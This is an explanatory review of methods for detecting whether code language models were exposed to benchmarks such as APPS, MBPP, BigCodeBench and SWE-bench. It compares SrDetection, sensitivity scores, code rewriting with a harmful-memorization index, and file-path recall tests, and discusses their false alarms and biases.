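They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of exposed problems that are flagged). Each score is the average of the F1 for exposed problems and the F1 for unseen ones. On this scale, a detector that gives every problem the same answer scores about 33, and one that answers at random scores 50.

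| Model and access | One pass | Three passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities | 74.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, token probabilities | 70.0 | 81.9 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outputs only | 53.0 | 66.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, outputs only | 49.6 | 62.8 | 78.5 |

With token probabilities, SrDetection did far better than the existing methods, the best of which scored 52.4 for Qwen2.5-7B after one training pass. Several of those methods classified nearly every item the same way, so badly chosen thresholds may explain part of their poor results. With outputs only, SrDetection was barely better than chance after one pass. The models were tested right after training, as in PEARL's test, so ordinary exposure would be even harder to detect.

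SrDetection's score depends heavily on the number of variants. With token probabilities and one pass of training, it scored 33.4 on Qwen2.5-7B with one variant, 69.3 with three, 71.6 with five and 74.8 with ten. It would also score 33.4 by giving every item the same answer.

The F1 score doesn't show how SrDetection's errors divide between missed items and false alarms, but the published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work this out. After five passes, SrDetection flagged about 98% of the problems that Qwen2.5-7B had trained on and about 17% of those it had not. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were over 99% and about 31%. A flag multiplied the odds of exposure by about 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10 for PEARL on Pythia. The absence of a flag was much stronger evidence against exposure than it was with PEARL, because SrDetection missed hardly any exposed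 problems.

These false-alarm rates are surprisingly high given how Li and colleagues chose the problems. To limit earlier exposure, they first discarded every problem whose original version was already the easiest for the model, so SrDetection would have flagged none of the remaining problems before the extra training. Training on one half of APPS must have made the original versions in the other half easier too, perhaps because the model learned how APPS solutions usually look.

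Because of the filter, the test also cannot measure the most obvious kind of false alarm, in which the original is easiest for a model that never trained on it. Such false alarms may be common. Only 2,112 problems passed the filter for Qwen2.5-7B and 4,412 for Llama 3.1 8B. If Li and colleagues began with all 10,000 APPS problems, they discarded 79% and 56%, respectively. Some of the discarded problems had probably been in the models' training data and others had not, and the experiment cannot separate the two groups.

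### Results on the same benchmarks

Several of the 15 models belong to families that Djiré and colleagues also tested. The table includes one model from each of three such families and shows the share of items that SrDetection flagged using token probabilities. The StarCoder model is the same size in both studies, but the sensitivity study used larger versions of the other two, CodeLlama (13 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion).

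| Benchmark | StarCoder2-15B | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Sensitivity study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 54.5% | 32.7% | 60.8% | StarCoder far above the rest |
| HumanEval | 9.8% | 15.8% | 70.7% | No model singled out |
| MBPP | 9.4% | 3.4% | 9.3% | Raised for every model |
| BigCodeBench | 64.9% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 0.4 to 0.7, for test generation |

By both methods, StarCoder shows more signs of exposure to APPS than CodeLlama does. The results conflict for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has a higher rate than StarCoder on APPS but was among the models with the lowest sensitivity scores. They also conflict for MBPP, which has the lowest rate of the four benchmarks for all three models but was the code generation benchmark on which every model had raised sensitivity.

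StarCoder 2 was trained on the training half of APPS, which allows a check on SrDetection, as it did for the sensitivity score. If SrDetection flagged all of that half and one in eleven of the other problems, it would flag 54.5% of APPS, which matches the observed rate. The match is probably luck, because the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on the same APPS problems but have rates of 41.3% and 44.0%. A better check would be to count the flags in each half of APPS separately, since they should be concentrated in the training half if SrDetection works.

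Li and colleagues describe their results as largely in line with those of Zhou and colleagues, who searched the first StarCoder's training data for benchmark items. Both studies find that APPS is more exposed than MBPP, but their estimates for APPS differ widely. Zhou and colleagues found 10.8% of APPS in the training data, while SrDetection flags 41% to 55% for StarCoder 2. Part of this difference may be real, since StarCoder 2's developers deliberately added APPS problems. Exposure to APPS also seems to raise scores. StarCoder-7B's pass rate was 4.9 times as high on the problems that Zhou and colleagues found as on the others, although widely copied problems may also be easier.

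The disagreement is much larger on BigCodeBench. Zhou and colleagues found none of its tasks in the first StarCoder's data, while SrDetection flags about two thirds of them for StarCoder 2. Li and colleagues suggest that their method may reveal leakage that a search for overlapping text misses.

### When the original comes first without exposure

SrDetection has no threshold to set, but it still has a false-alarm rate. If the original and its ten variants were interchangeable for a model that had seen none of them, each would be equally likely to have the lowest perplexity, and the original would have it one time in 11, or 9.1%. A benchmark with a rate of 9.1% therefore shows no sign of exposure. StarCoder2-15B's rates on HumanEval and MBPP are very close to that, which fits its developers' report that they removed both benchmarks from its code files.

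The outputs-only test has a lower baseline because ties are common. If a model reproduces none of the seven-token runs in any version, all 11 versions score zero, and SrDetection does not flag the item.

However, the versions are not really interchangeable, because programmers and language models both have naming habits. On MBPP, ten of the 15 models have rates below 9.1%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a rate of only 1.1%, much too low to be chance in a benchmark of this size. For this model, at least one variant is almost always easier than the original, perhaps because the language model that wrote the variants picked more conventional names than MBPP uses. Exposure to an MBPP exercise would have to outweigh this disadvantage for SrDetection to flag it, so a low rate on MBPP is weak evidence that a model never saw the benchmark.

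BigCodeBench has the opposite bias, and release dates show how strong it is. SrDetection flags 90.3% of BigCodeBench's tasks (about 1,030 of 1,140) for CodeLlama-7B, although the model is about ten months older than the benchmark. Meta's *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023) is dated August 24, 2023, and only the 70-billion-parameter model was added later. Hugging Face's announcement of the benchmark, *BigCodeBench* (2024), is dated June 18, 2024.

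According to Hugging Face, the tasks began as single lines of Python from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. GPT-4 expanded these lines into whole functions, then refined them and added tests with guidance from 20 programmers. CodeLlama, released in August 2023, may have trained on some of the original lines, but it could hardly have seen the finished functions. SrDetection compares versions of the finished functions, so nearly all of the 1,030 flags must be false alarms.

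The most likely cause is that the original names are more natural than the new ones. Programmers who load a table with the Python library pandas usually name it `df`, so any other name is less obvious, and a list of ten alternatives will include some that programmers rarely use. GPT-4 helped write BigCodeBench, which may strengthen this effect, because language models tend to choose names to which other language models also assign high probability.

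Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, trained simple language models on popular software projects and tested them on Java code from other projects. They compared each piece of code with versions that do the same thing, made for example by turning `i = i + 1` into `i = 1 + i` or by shuffling the variable names. The models generally predicted the original better, even though they could not have seen it in training. In a separate experiment, people also tended to prefer the versions that the models predicted better, which suggests that programmers write code in familiar forms partly because others will read it.

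These experiments used much smaller models and did not use ten invented sets of names, so they cannot explain the exact figure of 90.3%. But they confirm that an original can be easier for a model than its variants even if the model has never been exposed to it. The outputs-only version of SrDetection has the same weakness, because a model that continues a program with the usual names will match the original more often than a variant with unusual ones. This version of SrDetection flagged 50.0% of BigCodeBench for CodeLlama-7B, more than five times the rate expected if the original and its variants were interchangeable.

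For the same reason, the rates of later models on BigCodeBench are little evidence of whether they saw the tasks. The highest rate, 97.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is only 7.4 points above that of a model that almost certainly never saw them. The bias also varies between models. StarCoder 2 is older than BigCodeBench too, but its rates are between 64.9% and 68.5%.

### Comparing models again

CodeLlama's result suggests that comparing models on the same benchmark is a better way to read the rates. Every model is tested on the same originals and variants, so much of the bias from natural names cancels out. Some of it remains, since StarCoder2-15B and CodeLlama-7B differ by 25 points on BigCodeBench, although neither was likely trained on it. So a gap between two models has to be large to count as evidence of exposure.

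By this standard, StarCoder's result on APPS looks more like exposure than the raw rate suggests. StarCoder2-15B scores 25 points below CodeLlama-7B on BigCodeBench and 6 points below it on HumanEval, but 22 points above it on APPS. StarCoder2-7B, the same size as CodeLlama-7B, shows a similar pattern and leads it by 11 points on APPS. This supports the main finding of Djiré and colleagues for code generation, that StarCoder behaves unusually on APPS.

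The comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on APPS is less informative. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate is only 6 points higher than StarCoder2-15B's, and a difference of that size could easily come from how strongly each model is biased toward natural names. The sensitivity score ranks the two models in the opposite order, but the small difference makes this weak evidence against the score.

Qwen2.5-Coder's rate on HumanEval is harder to explain without exposure. At 70.7%, it is 55 points above CodeLlama-7B's, but the two models differ by only one point on BigCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers filtered out test problems, but the filter could have missed copies that paired a reworded description with the original code. The outputs-only test gives much weaker support for exposure, with rates of 18.9% and 11.6%.

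If Qwen2.5-Coder trained on versions of HumanEval, its low sensitivity scores show that exposure doesn't always make a model fragile. HumanEval's problems are short and fairly easy, so a capable model can solve a paraphrase whether or not it has memorized the original. An auditor who used only sensitivity scores would miss this exposure, and one who used only SrDetection would find it but couldn't tell whether it had raised the model's score.

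### Rewriting the problem so that the answer changes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the problem itself in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (an earlier version was titled *Memorize or Generalize?*). In their procedure, called code rewriting, GPT-5 alters one piece of logic in the reference solution and then adjusts the description to match. The new problem looks like the old one but has a different correct answer.

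One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that converts a whole number to binary, so 8 becomes "1000". The rewritten exercise asks for the digits in reverse order, so 8 becomes "0001". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original and failed the rewritten version.

Perturbation and rewriting have opposite effects on a model with a strong memory:

| What the model does with the variant | Perturbation (same answer) | Rewriting (new answer) |
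|---|---|---|
| Gives the remembered answer | Passes | Fails with code close to the original |
| Works out a correct answer | Passes | Passes |
| Neither remembers nor works it out | Fails | Fails, usually with different code |

Perturbation can reveal memorization only if the change disrupts recall. Rewriting can reveal it when recall survives the change, so it could detect memorization that renaming variables doesn't disrupt. Such memorization is one possible explanation for the low scores on Defects4J.

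Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements in what they call the Harmful Memorization Index (HMI):

HMI = similarity × relative drop in accuracy

Similarity is measured between the model's answer to the rewritten problem and the solution to the original one, based on both code structure and tokens, and averaged over all problems. The relative drop is 1 minus the accuracy on rewritten problems divided by the accuracy on the originals, or zero if accuracy rises. On BigCodeBench, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a similarity of 0.236 and a relative drop of 0.395, so its HMI, the product of the two, was 0.093.

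Multiplying similarity by failure keeps the index low when a model fails with unrelated code or reuses familiar code correctly. But because the index multiplies two averages, a model could have a misleadingly high HMI even if it writes code similar to the original only on the problems it passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a version that multiplies similarity and failure for each problem separately. They report no HMI for a model that solves under 10% of the original problems or fewer than 50 of them, to avoid misreading the scores of models that fail throughout.

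The HMI did not rise steadily with model size. On MBPP+, a set of 378 MBPP exercises, it fell from 0.072 for the smallest Qwen2.5 Instruct model to zero for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, the largest model still had an HMI of 0.114. Its answers were not especially close to the original solutions, but it solved 44% of the original tasks and only 27% of the rewritten ones.

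To check that new wording was not the cause, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 paraphrase the original descriptions without changing the task. (They generated a third type of variant, mutation, but the current version of the paper gives no results for it.) The average relative drops for the Qwen2.5 Instruct models were:

| Benchmark | Paraphrase | Code rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.000 | 0.118 |
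| BigCodeBench | 0.054 | 0.459 |

GPT-5's paraphrases slightly raised the accuracy of all six models on MBPP+. In the sensitivity study, BART's paraphrases of MBPP led to raised sensitivity scores for every model. If the models had depended on MBPP's exact wording, GPT-5's paraphrases should have lowered their accuracy. More likely, some of BART's paraphrases lost a requirement, or noise inflated the scores. Both findings can also be true, because a model may fail some exercises after rewording and solve others that it had failed before. Its average accuracy would then stay the same even though many individual exercises had high sensitivity scores.

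A large drop after rewriting does not prove memorization. Requests for reversed binary digits are less common than requests for ordinary ones, so a model that was never trained on the original exercise might still write the ordinary conversion. Four programmers compared the pairs and judged 91% of the rewritten MBPP+ problems and 79% of the BigCodeBench ones to be about as difficult as the originals. The rest were almost evenly split between harder and easier. Greater difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, but these ratings do not rule out the possibility that the model defaults to the more common task.

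Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a high HMI does not prove exposure, and their experiments with further training show why. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the solutions to four fifths of BigCodeBench. HMI on the remaining fifth, which this training did not include, rose from 0.072 to 0.182. The model had apparently come to rely more on the usual solutions to such tasks. When they instead rewarded the model for code that passed the tests, HMI rose only to 0.080, but accuracy on the original tasks also improved only half as much.

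### Recall without a variant

An auditor can avoid the problems of variants by asking a model for something it could hardly know without prior exposure. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a bug report and the name of the repository, and asked which file needed to change. The models saw none of the code and no list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real fix changed.

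OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some bug reports mention a file path or contain an import statement that reveals part of one, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy without those reports. For comparison, they used other tasks from SWE-bench, newer bug reports from the same repositories, and reports from seven other popular Python projects.

| Source of the bug reports | Reports | All ten models | o3 | o3, without revealing reports |
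|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60% to 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57% to 71% | 69% | 63% |
| Newer reports, same repositories | 217 | 43% to 59% | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 46% to 56% | 55% | 47% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy for the other projects, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3.

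A model can reach 55% accuracy on the other projects without having memorized the benchmark. Large Python projects have orderly folders, and a report that names a faulty class often suggests where to find it. The models have also very probably trained on the code of all these projects, which helps them guess the path even if they never saw the report or its fix. Only the difference in accuracy between the benchmark and the comparison tasks can count as evidence that a model memorized benchmark items.

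That difference is 21 points for o3, and Liang and colleagues attribute much of it to the models' special familiarity with the repositories in SWE-bench. Their chart gives this explanation little support, since o3 did only 4 points better on newer reports from those repositories than on reports from other projects. It did 17 points better on SWE-bench Verified than on newer reports from the same repositories. Memory of the older reports and their fixes could explain this larger gap, but so could changes in the repositories, because newer reports may concern files that programmers added or moved after the model's training data ended.

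The 7-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and other SWE-bench tasks is weaker evidence of memorization, because people selected the verified tasks partly for their quality, and a clearer report makes the file easier to guess. One version of GPT-4o scored 4 points higher on the other tasks.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and had models rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token runs in its answers matched the real code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% for newer reports from the same repositories and 13.9% for other projects. The contrast is sharper than for file names, and long runs of identical tokens are harder to guess than a path. But a fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model may be reproducing an old version that it saw in many copies of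 the project, rather than the fix.

The most direct test checked whether models, given only the lines just before each change, would reproduce the repaired code word for word. Claude 4 Opus did so for at least one of the changes in 31.6% of the items, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues report no such figures for fixes the models had not seen. A single-line fix can be easy to guess from the lines above it, so these percentages are upper estimates of how many fixes the models had memorized.

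Remembering a file's path also saves a model only a few steps in an ordinary SWE-bench run. The model can search the repository for the class or error message in the bug report, and it still has to write a fix that passes the tests.
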